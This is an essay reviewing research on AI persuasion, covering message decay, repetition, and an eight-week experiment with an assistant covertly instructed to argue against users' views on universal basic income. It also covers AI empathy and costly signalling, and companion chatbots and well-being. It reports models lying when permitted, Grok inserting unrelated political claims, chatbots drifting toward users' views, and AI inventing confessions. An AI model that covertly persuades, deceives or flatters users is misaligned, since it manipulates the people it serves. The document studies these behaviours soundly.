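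Whether making many claims quickly counts as manipulation depends partly on whether the listener can assess them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for the listener to check many of them. If the operator knows that the claims are false, this is manipulation by deception. Making many true and relevant claims is harder to condemn, since the listener can look them up afterwards and find that they are true.

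Chatbot users may even end up better informed. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials in which 2,858 people in Britain researched topics such as immigration and climate change. Using a chatbot increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones as much as searching the web did, and took slightly less time. The results held when the researchers told the chatbot to argue for one side. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be "somewhat exaggerated".

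This is more reassuring about ordinary use than about deliberate deception. The persuasive chatbot in these trials was instructed to take a side but not to invent evidence, and its users had set out to learn about a subject. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues gave their models permission to lie, and most of them did. Both sets of results make sense if listeners mostly learn whatever the model tells them. In that case, the accuracy of what they learn depends on whoever trains and instructs the model, and a swindler using an open model has no reason to instruct it to be accurate.

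### Several months later

In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 re-rated their opinions. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead. In the donation experiment, neither talking to a canvasser nor talking to the AI had a detectable effect after about four and a half months.

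Psychological theory predicts that opinions formed without much thought tend not to last, so if the AI's long, rapid messages worked by giving people no time to think, their effects should have faded especially quickly. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans' effect. This counts against that explanation, but only weakly, because the human figure is so uncertain that the true share could easily be higher than the AI's.

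Other effects, measured over shorter periods, have lasted better. In the 2025 experiments, around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and the reduction in conspiracy beliefs in the 2024 study hardly faded in two months. Perhaps conspiracy beliefs stayed lower because few people hear a new defence of their particular theory, whereas they keep hearing arguments about taxes and immigration from all sides.

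A persuader would probably have to talk to the person again to keep more than a point or two of the original effect. A chatbot can do this with only a little more computing, if the person is willing, whereas a canvasser has to work another evening. An eight-week field experiment has since tested what repetition adds.

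## Persuasion repeated over weeks

A chatbot never tires, so it can have the same argument with someone month after month. A short calculation shows why we should not assume that each conversation adds its full effect to whatever remains of the earlier ones. If it did, a chatbot's patience and availability would make it extraordinarily influential.

### Why the effects cannot simply be added

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on policy opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 in about ten months. Suppose it shrank by the same proportion every month, and call the share that survives one month r. Then

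12.9 × r¹⁰ = 1.9,

which makes r about 0.826. Suppose also that the AI talks to the same person once a month and that each conversation adds another 12.9 points. The total after the second conversation is 12.9 + (0.826 × 12.9), or about 23.6 points. It keeps rising until a month's fading cancels a month's gain, which happens at

12.9 / (1 − r) ≈ 74 points.

This is not credible on a scale from 0 to 100, where someone who started at 40 could move up only 60 points. With weekly conversations, the same formula gives about 300 points.

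Both assumptions are doubtful. Shifts in opinion seem to fade quickly at first and slowly later, since around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. If 40% remained after every month, the total shift from monthly conversations would level off at about 22 points. A second conversation may also add less than the first, because the person has already heard the best arguments. In the experiments with fast and slow AI, halving the number of claims reduced the shift by about 2.6 points. If a second conversation only doubles the number of claims a person has heard, it might add 2.6 points instead of 12.9. If it only restores what has faded, the total shift will never exceed 12.9 points.

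The same starting figures therefore allow almost any answer from 13 points to 74. Participants in these experiments could return for several sessions, but each session within a study covered a different issue. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

### Older research on repetition

Long before chatbots, psychologists found that repeating a message can help or harm a persuader. Repetition helps with simple statements, because people find a familiar statement easier to take in and tend to mistake that ease for a sign that it is true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that it affects even people who know the facts.

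An argument becomes less persuasive when it is repeated too often. In 1979 the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty played students a recorded argument one, three or five times. Agreement rose with a few repetitions and then fell, while objections became rarer and then more common. The usual explanation is that people need a few hearings to absorb an argument, then grow bored or irritated and start looking for faults. Advertisers call the decline "wear-out" and try to delay it by varying their advertisements.

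A chatbot should be able to delay wear-out longer than a recording can, because it can present new evidence each time and respond to whatever the person said last. But it has to keep steering towards the same conclusion, and the person may eventually notice. People who feel pressured to think or act in a certain way often push back, a response that the psychologist Jack Brehm named "reactance" in 1966.

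Weak arguments can also make people harder to persuade later. In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire found that people who had encountered and refuted a weak attack on a belief were better at resisting a stronger one later. He compared this to inoculation. Some campaigns now use this method against misinformation by showing people weakened forms of it in advance. A chatbot that repeats the same weak argument every week might make its users more resistant to the idea it is promoting.

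### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested repeated persuasion in conditions close to ordinary use. The three political scientists built an AI assistant with the usual features, such as web search, file uploads and voice conversations. In the summer of 2026 they invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to try it, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, participants did paid tasks with the assistant to get used to it, such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

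The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks. The 1,422 people in the covert group had an assistant secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone without conditions. The other 1,738 kept the ordinary assistant. The researchers assigned 632 of these to have one conversation, during the final survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI. About 81% of each group answered that survey. Everyone could earn $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

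Velez and colleagues chose UBI because it should be an easy subject for persuasion. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, politicians of very different kinds have backed similar ideas, and it fits into conversations about jobs, money or AI. The assistant had a hidden instruction to explain what UBI is and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted naturally. If a second model flagged a closing paragraph about UBI as forced, the system removed it before the user saw it.

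| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes to UBI (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about UBI per persuasive conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

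The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and the one-point shift in support for the monthly payment could easily be due to chance. The open conversation was about ten times as effective.

This comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes, whereas many people in the covert group had last read about UBI days or weeks before the final survey. A second survey four weeks later would have shown how much of each effect lasted, but Velez and colleagues cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. If the open conversation's effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in 2025, it would still have been about 0.14 standard deviations after a month, four times the covert effect.

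In seven weekly surveys, the difference between the covert group and the others on one UBI question stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations. None of these differences was distinguishable from zero, and they showed no clear upward trend, although repetition should have made the gap grow steadily.

### How much persuasion the participants received

People in the covert group held 92,308 sessions with the assistant, or about 65 each. The assistant mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of their conversations, and after five weeks two-thirds of the group had not encountered the subject. The researchers then put an economic news story and some suggested questions about money on every participant's home page. By the end of the study, the share who had encountered UBI had risen from a third to 60%, which would otherwise have taken an estimated 11 more weeks.

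The assistant did not always argue for its assigned side when it mentioned the issue. When it was assigned to oppose UBI, it often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. The average person in the covert group had 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued for its assigned side, and 56% had none.

By these figures, the average participant read roughly 120 words about UBI in eight weeks, compared with about 212 in the single open conversation. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what a company could achieve by slipping a political opinion into everyday chats, but much weaker evidence of what eight weeks of sustained argument would do, because hardly anyone received that.

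The small number of mentions cannot fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that, for people whose assistant argued its side at least once because of the instruction, the effect was 0.068 standard deviations, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. They also used each person's earlier chats to predict how many openings the assistant would find. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

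How recently people had a conversation that could have led to UBI may have mattered more. The covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people who had one within a day of the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had one within a week. This would fit with each remark having a small effect that faded within days. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because people's own choice of subjects determined which group they were in.

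A side experiment about social media helps rule out the possibility that the hidden instructions didn't work. During the first four weeks, the researchers randomly gave the 4,423 enrolled users either a version of the assistant that argued social media is good for mental health or one that gave a balanced account. They paid the users to discuss the subject. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.10 three weeks later, stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for several weeks after that, and was 0.03 by the final survey, no longer distinguishable from zero. A chatbot with a concealed aim can evidently change opinions when people spend time on the subject, and some of the change can last for weeks. Most people in the UBI experiment spent almost no time discussing UBI with the chatbot.

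### The scarce attention of the listener

These results support the objection that the persuader's time was never the main constraint. Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, observed in 1971 that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so abundant information makes attention scarce. A chatbot can talk to a million people at once, but each of them still has about 16 waking hours a day and many other demands on that time. If a hundred companies and campaigns use chatbots, they will have to compete for the same hours.

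People give very little of this time to politics. On the researchers' platform, 0.04% of conversations concerned abortion, 0.3% immigration and 0.7% the war in Iran. Economic problems made up 1.8%, which is why UBI looked promising. Velez and colleagues also cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the American midterm elections. Only about 0.5% of American conversations with its model Claude concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a recommendation on how to vote in about one in 10,000.

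Recruitment for the experiment was difficult too. The researchers emailed 4.97 million voters and offered payment, but only 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand, became users. Many voters probably never opened the email, and a familiar company would no doubt have done better. But getting people to open a message is a large part of any persuader's problem.

Velez and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps: a person has to receive a message and then accept it. The average effect on a population is roughly the share of people who receive the message multiplied by its effect on them. An open conversation with an effect of 0.36 standard deviations would have to reach about one user in ten to match the covert instruction's average effect on everyone. If it reached one in a hundred, its average effect would be about a tenth as large. Unlimited attention helps a great deal with acceptance, because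 a chatbot can prepare a long, well-informed answer for anyone who will read it, but it helps less with getting people to receive the message. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise point out that the number of people who see online content varies far more than its persuasiveness, so reach can matter more than skill for mass persuasion.

A company could try to get round this by making its chatbot raise politics more often. xAI's chatbot Grok gave an extreme example in May 2025, when it inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Velez and colleagues argue that such behaviour is easy to detect and drives users away. Even their restrained version made people slightly more likely to find the assistant biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The researchers also generated replies to the opening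 messages of 437 covert conversations under the open instruction. A program that predicts which replies users will like scored the more forceful replies lower.

The commercial penalty may be smaller than this implies. People in the covert group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, though the weekly payment gave them a reason to continue. The evidence for their reluctance to keep using it comes from a survey. Users who have stored years of documents and conversations with one company might tolerate a good deal of mild bias before leaving.

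A company also has some control over the first step. The news story and suggested questions nearly doubled the share of people who encountered the subject, without forcing anyone to discuss it. Assistants that send unprompted messages, such as Dots and Muse, give their makers a stronger way to do this. Even a very small effect can be harmful. Velez and colleagues note that a shift of this size could matter in a close election, and parallelism makes it cheap to produce. No campaign could pay people to monitor 92,308 private conversations and add two sentences when the opportunity arose.

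### Four weekly debates

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian project in which 770 adults each discussed one topic with one language model in four weekly sessions. The topic was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Each participant began by writing at least 50 words about their position, then exchanged ten messages with the model. Hidden text added to the participants' messages instructed the model to point out fallacies in their arguments and never to let them change the subject.

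After each session, participants rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports that people tended to keep their first position even after repeated conversations, a pattern it calls "longitudinal inertia". People who were more trusting of language models, more agreeable, more extraverted or fonder of demanding thinking reported more change. Together, personal characteristics and measures of how people took part predicted about a third of the variation in reported change.

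The evidence in that paper does not fully support its title. The models had no instructions to persuade people of a particular view, and the study had no control group that went without the debates. Participants also estimated how much they had changed their own minds, and an agreeable person who likes AI may report being influenced whether or not they were. Still, if four sessions of criticism had steadily weakened people's convictions, their ratings should have shown some sign of it.

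Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four sessions, and the data from 770 of them passed the quality checks. Those who stayed were presumably more willing than most people to argue with a chatbot about the same subject four times.

In a month-long study by Rani and colleagues, 67 participants judged whether news pictures with headlines were real or fake, then discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer using evidence from web searches. With the chatbot's help, their accuracy rose by 21% on average. When they judged new items alone, they did 15.3% worse in the fourth week than at the start. The chatbot could repeatedly change their minds about individual items, but this didn't give them a lasting ability to judge such items. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so boredom or harder items could explain part of the decline.

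### Diminishing returns within a conversation

Influence can level off even within a single conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their belief after every message from an AI persuader. Of the 84 people whose ratings they grouped by pattern, 44 hardly moved, ending about 4 points from where they had started on a 100-point scale. The other 40 ended about 44 points away. They moved mostly early on, then drifted part of the way back. A persuader who kept going would have gained little from the first group and might have lost some of its influence on the second.

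In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) found a similar slowing in an experiment with 266 Americans on everyday controversies, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. Some participants read a fixed statement against their own view, while the others argued with GPT-4o for at least ten minutes. Those who argued with the chatbot changed their stance less and less as the conversation went on. By the end, they had moved about 0.9 points on a five-point scale, in one direction or the other, compared with 0.75 points for those who only read the statement.

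The chatbot moved further than the people did, by 1.2 points in its standard version and 1.5 when it had personal information about the user. In about two-thirds of the cases where the two sides ended closer together, the chatbot had moved more. Patience helps a persuader only if the chatbot keeps to its position. A model whose training rewards agreement may continue indefinitely but gradually adopt the user's view. A firmer instruction or a different model might prevent this.

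### Changes that last

One small experiment found no fading in a chatbot's persuasive effect over two weeks. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. For four of the acts, each participant then talked with a chatbot that tried to change their rating. For another four, the chatbot talked about something else. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five.

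When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 when participants returned 14 to 16 days later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which suggests that many had not noticed the attempt to persuade them. The chatbots had small and inconsistent effects on how severely people would punish the acts.

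Teng and colleagues suggest that the influence grew over the two weeks, but the further movement was small enough to be chance. The design also pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate the same thing again. The acts in the comparison condition had average ratings close to the middle, so they would not have shown this drift. The researchers report that additional analyses ruled out the drift as an explanation. But only 26 people contributed to the result for strictness, and a larger trial could easily find a smaller effect.

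If the result holds up, a second session would start from the shifted judgement instead of the original one, but the study did not include a second session. As with conspiracy beliefs, the change may have lasted because participants seldom heard anyone argue the other side. If so, lasting influence would depend partly on how private the subject is.

### When the subject is the user's own life

The covert assistant failed for lack of openings, largely because few conversations were about the one policy it targeted. A companion chatbot or a romance scammer talks about the user's day, worries, family and plans, which the user usually brings up unasked. Over 65 sessions in eight weeks, an assistant with an opening in every session would have had about 30 times as many chances as the covert assistant took. A listener's attention is still limited, but people who come to talk about themselves have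 already chosen to give it to the conversation.

AI can affect what people think about such subjects. In one part of their study, Moore and colleagues asked 106 people to name a real decision they faced, which a model turned into a statement such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role". An AI then argued against each person's leaning. Their views moved significantly more than those of people who had chatted about something unrelated. The researchers measured this straight after the conversation, so the result does not show what anyone went on to do. In the debates that Jiang and colleagues studied, exchanges in which participants told personal stories were the most likely to change the person's or the chatbot's stance.

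In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The AI introduced a new topic each day, such as setting boundaries or repairing strained relationships. How close people felt to the AI, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it knew anything about them. Growing closeness is not the same as persuasion, and all three groups in the trial used an AI, so they can't be compared with people who used none. But if people come to value an adviser more simply by returning to it, availability could increase its influence without the adviser repeating any argument. The paper also cites research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes.

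Wear-out is also less of a problem for a swindler than for a campaigner. Listeners may tire of hearing the same policy conclusion every week, but most messages in a romance-baiting scam don't try to persuade the victim of anything. The repeated contact builds the relationship, and the persuasion that follows may take only a few days.

The eight-week experiment did not test this sequence. Participants spent three months getting to know one assistant, but a different chatbot argued openly about UBI, inside a survey. It is unknown whether the familiar assistant would have been more persuasive. The covert effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the assistant before the treatment began and 0.021 among those who had not, but the difference could be due to chance. In the romance-baiting trial, the request to install an app came after a week of daily messages. No stranger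 made the same request on the first day, so the trial cannot show how much the week contributed.

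## Attention taken as a sign of care

A week of friendly messages may make a person more willing to install an app when asked, even if none of the messages argued for it. People treat attention as evidence about whoever gives it. Someone who listens to us for an hour probably cares what happens to us, and someone who cares is less likely to give us bad advice. Attention can therefore persuade people before they hear any argument, and love bombing depends on this. But the inference makes sense only if the giver has to give something up to provide the attention.

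### What an hour of listening proves

Economists and biologists developed the theory of costly signalling in the 1970s to explain how people and animals can convince one another when empty claims are easy to make. An act is good evidence of commitment if an uncommitted person would be unwilling to do it. Spending an hour on the phone with someone the night before a deadline is harder to fake than saying "I care about you", because a person who didn't care would usually rather work or sleep.

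Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising an estimate in the light of evidence, gives the strength of the signal:

odds that they care, afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the hour if they care ÷ chance of the hour if they don't).

Suppose, with invented numbers, Anna thinks there is a 50% chance that a friend cares about her. The friend is busy, and would give her an hour 60% of the time if he cared but only 10% if he didn't. He is six times as likely to give her the hour if he cares, so getting it raises her estimate from 50% to 86%.

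| Listener | Chance of an hour if they care | Chance if they don't | Anna's estimate beforehand | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy friend | 60% | 10% | 50% | 86% |
| Friend with nothing else to do | 90% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Chatbot | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

A starting estimate of 50% is generous to the chatbot, but the result does not depend on it. The chatbot listens to everyone, so the ratio is 1 and Anna's estimate stays the same, even after a thousand hours.

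Experiments with money support the idea that a signal's price matters. *Intuitive and deliberative processes underlying commitment signaling for cooperative assortment* reports three studies in which 2,223 people played a game about contributing to a common fund and could pay to signal their commitment. When players had to decide quickly, only expensive signals distinguished cooperators from selfish players.

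A swindler will also put time and effort into a target if the expected return is high enough, so human attention was never proof of sincerity. But the effort required did limit how often swindlers could fake it. Suppose that 100 sincere people and 100 swindlers each write to a stranger on a dating app, and that 40 of the sincere people are still writing every day after a month. If only five of the swindlers can keep this up without software, 40 of the 45 people still writing (89%) are sincere. If software lets all 100 swindlers continue, only 40 of 140 (29%) are. Persistence would then be a reason for suspicion, but a target who still took it as a sign of sincerity would be as trusting as before.

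### Comparing replies from people and AI

Many people who know they are talking to a machine still report feeling heard, which means feeling that someone has understood what they said, accepts it and cares about it. They report this even though, by the reasoning above, they should learn nothing from the machine's attention about whether anyone cares.

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked 556 people to compare pairs of replies, one by GPT-4 and one by a human, to short accounts of good and bad experiences. The human replies came from the best five of ten online writers in two of the four experiments, and from volunteers from a Toronto crisis line in the other two. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate on average in all four experiments, including when they knew which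 replies came from the AI.

These participants were judging replies to other people's troubles, and the crisis volunteers normally help callers by telephone, where tone of voice and silence matter. In a 2024 experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, cited by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, participants instead described a difficult situation of their own and got a reply from a person or an AI, with a label that sometimes misstated which. The AI's replies made them feel more heard, but they felt less heard by any reply they thought came from an AI. With accurate labels, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and people felt about equally heard by either.

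Thornton (2026), in *Reframing the performance and ethics of "empathic" AI*, attributes the quality of the AI's replies to the "wisdom of the crowd". When many people guess an animal's weight, their errors tend to cancel out, so the average is more accurate than most of the individual guesses. A language model has learned from a vast number of human attempts at consolation, and its replies may similarly lack the clumsiness of any one person's. This would explain why the replies are well worded, but it would not explain why people feel cared for when they read them.

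### What changes when people know the source

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 people, that isolated the effect of believing a human wrote a reply. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written them. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. Those who thought another participant had written it rated it 0.34 standard deviations more empathic than those who thought an AI had.

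Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated this study with a different AI model and 272 participants, and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. Both effects are modest. With a difference of 0.34, a randomly chosen person who believed in a human author would give a higher rating than one who didn't about six times in ten. Both of Zhao's groups, including the one that thought a machine had written the replies, rated their empathy above 8 out of 10 on average.

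The label's effect depended on the kind of empathy a reply expressed. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, Rubin and colleagues had the AI write some replies that showed understanding, some that shared the person's feelings and some that offered concern and support. The label made almost no difference to the replies that showed understanding, but it mattered for the other two kinds.

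A reply can demonstrate understanding but not care. If a man writes that he dreads his father's funeral and that he and his brother no longer speak, a reply that connects the two shows that the chatbot understood what he wrote, regardless of the effort needed to produce it. "I'm here for you" doesn't demonstrate care, so he has to decide whether to believe it.

Habit may explain some of the rest. Until a few years ago, a patient and detailed reply to a personal problem almost always came from a person who had spent time on it. People may still respond to such replies as they always have, even when they know a machine wrote them, much as Galanti enjoyed compliments she recognised as love bombing. Thornton also draws an analogy with placebos, which can help some patients who know they are taking them. Nobody has shown that habit is the cause, though. If it is, the comfort might fade as people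 get used to machines that write this way.

### Choosing a human anyway

Rubin and colleagues also let participants choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. Many chose to wait because they expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings and care more. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, some participants chose to wait for a human who would read their story without replying. The quality of a reply cannot explain their preference, since they chose human attention without one.

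Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, truthfully labelled each reply as coming from a human or an AI. In three of their studies, participants imagined themselves in several situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died, and each time chose whether to receive a reply from a human or an AI. In the fourth, 148 people described events from their own lives and made the same choice. Participants chose humans between 57% and 62% of the time, but they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and said those replies made them feel more heard.

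The AI's lead depended on who wrote the human replies. It was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when five undergraduates had each written 40 replies, but only about 0.2 points against replies that earlier researchers had selected for their quality or obtained from crisis responders. For real events, with a different stranger writing each human reply, the lead was 0.26 points. Participants also rated replies only from the source they had chosen, and they may have chosen the AI for problems that suited it. None of the replies came from a friend, so these results give little evidence about whether a chatbot can make people feel more heard than someone who knows them can.

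### The dispute over what effort adds

Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, is one of the main defenders of AI empathy. In 2024 he published *In praise of empathic AI* with Daryl Cameron, Jason D'Cruz and Paul Bloom. By his account, the four had previously disagreed about the nature and limits of empathy. They argue that people often avoid empathising because it is tiring, and that those who do it for a living can burn out, whereas an AI doesn't tire, is available anywhere and replies consistently well. In their view, what matters is whether the person receiving the reply feels comforted and understood.

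Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and one of Rubin's co-authors, sees the effort of empathy as part of its value. In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), she argued that human empathy is limited and demanding, so giving it shows that the recipient matters to the giver, which is the costly-signalling argument applied to consolation. An AI's empathy takes no time or emotion, so it doesn't show that "the recipient holds any unique importance". In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry adds that empathy changes what people expect from a relationship, including how close it will be and how committed the other person will remain.

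Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, object that the value of empathy cannot depend so heavily on the recipient's beliefs. A parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child thinks it is genuine. They cite an experiment in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic, and they doubt that anyone who got a hug as a result would value it less for that reason. They also suggest that a personalised AI could supply the missing sense of uniqueness by treating one user as more important than anyone else.

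The example of the parent is persuasive about comfort, but the example of the personalised AI does not rebut the signalling argument. Software that becomes devoted to whoever opens the account would have been just as devoted to a neighbour who had signed up instead, so its devotion is not evidence of anything about the user. Users might still feel special, as many users of companion chatbots seem to, but the feeling would be based on a mistake about why they were chosen.

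Much of the remaining disagreement arises because people get two things from a sympathetic listener. One is relief, which a good reply at 2 a.m. can provide even if nobody sacrificed anything to give it. The other is knowledge of whom they can count on later, when they need money, a lift to hospital or a witness in court. Inzlicht and colleagues are right that human listeners often fail to provide relief, and Perry is right that a chatbot's attention cannot show people whom they can count on. The danger is that someone who finds relief in talking to a chatbot will assume that it is also committed to helping them.

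Wenger and colleagues tested the role of effort and found support for only half of Perry's account. Participants rated replies more highly when they thought the responder had put more effort into them. In the study with undergraduate writers that asked about effort after every reply, each extra point of perceived effort went with one extra point of empathy for human replies and 0.59 points for AI replies. But in all four studies, participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans had, even though they knew it was an AI. They may have answered as though the AI were a person, or they may not naturally think of its replies as effortless.

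The correlation is also ambiguous, because a better reply will seem to have taken more work. Perry has since varied the effort directly in experiments reported in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026), where perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

The two sides now agree on most of the findings. Inzlicht and Perry co-wrote *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that AI produces more empathic language, that people rate language as less empathic when they attribute it to AI, and that people still prefer human empathy.

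### When people suspect a ghostwriter

The unlimited attention AI offers can also reduce the value of attention from real people. Rubin and colleagues found that participants who thought a reply came from a human found it less empathic and supportive if they suspected that the human had used AI. Zhao's smaller replication found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. In the first experiment of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI or a human working with an AI. They found the advice with the human label more empathic than the other two, which they rated about the same.

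This suspicion protects people against swindlers, but it also harms honest friends. If a thoughtful message might have taken ten seconds, it is weaker evidence that the sender cares, even when the sender spent an hour on it. People who want to show that they care may have to do things that software cannot easily do for them, such as visiting.

### Debts and confidences

Attention from another person usually creates an obligation. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner argued in 1960 that nearly all societies expect people to return favours, and persuaders have long exploited this. Hare Krishna members, for example, used to press a flower on travellers in airports before asking for a donation. Someone who has spent an evening on our problems can expect some of our time in return, and may find it easier to persuade us to attend a meeting or lend them money.

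The debts people incur by accepting each other's attention help hold friendships together. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that empathy between people builds relationships they can turn to when they need help in future. A chatbot needs nothing in return. This must be a relief to people who hate to be a burden, and it deprives the chatbot of one means of persuasion, since the user has no favour to repay. However, some users of Replika have seen their companion as a partner with emotional needs and felt obliged to meet them. A sense of debt can then persuade these users, even though nobody has given anything up for them.

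When one person reveals something private, the other tends to reveal something similarly personal, and they come to trust each other as they take the same risk. A chatbot has no private life to reveal, though it can invent one. People may nevertheless tell it more than they would tell a person, because they don't expect it to judge them. The chatbot's operator can therefore learn a great deal about users without revealing anything in return. An AI that poses as a human can also make up a painful confession to get the user to confide in it.

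### Disclosure and well-being

People who confide in others generally have better well-being. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that among people who used chatbots mainly for company, those who confided more in the chatbot tended to have worse well-being. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, and measured well-being by averaging answers to six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. They also analysed 4,664 chat sessions that 237 of the participants donated. Nature Human Behaviour published the study in 2026.

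About 12% of participants said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots. They reported lower well-being than the others, and the gap was wider among people more willing to disclose personal matters to chatbots. For each additional standard deviation of disclosure, well-being was about 0.3 points lower among the companionship users and 0.08 points higher among everyone else. The researchers also identified companionship users from participants' descriptions of their chatbot relationships, which put about half the sample in that group. With this grouping, disclosure no longer made a statistically significant difference to the gap.

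Stanford University's summary of the research (2026) suggests that a lack of reciprocity may be a cause, since a chatbot cannot share confidences as a person can. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation, which Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge, is that unhappy people may turn to chatbots for company and have more painful things to tell them. This fits the donated chats, where 61% of conversations with a high level of disclosure involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. Talking to a chatbot is unlikely to have caused most of these troubles.

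The measure of well-being adds to the problem because it includes loneliness and lack of support, which are themselves reasons to seek a companion. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship and disclosed more to them. A survey taken at one time cannot separate cause from effect, so Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users* (2026), goes beyond what the survey can establish, even with the word "may".

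A follow-up a year later provides somewhat better evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) resurveyed 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users. After adjusting for their earlier well-being, it found no reliable direct link between how much people had disclosed at the start and how they felt a year later (−0.04 standard deviations, p = 0.37). People who had disclosed more at the start tended to disclose more at the follow-up, which in turn went with lower well-being, but this indirect effect was tiny (−0.02 standard deviations) and only just statistically significant.

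Spending less time with people in person seemed to account for much of the link between disclosure and well-being at the follow-up. But the researchers measured in-person time only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use and well-being. Someone who became depressed during the year might have withdrawn from friends and then confided in a chatbot. The researchers' main models did not include a test of whether low well-being at the start led to more chatbot use later. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also dropped out, and those who were happier at the start were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction cannot fully make up for the missing answers.

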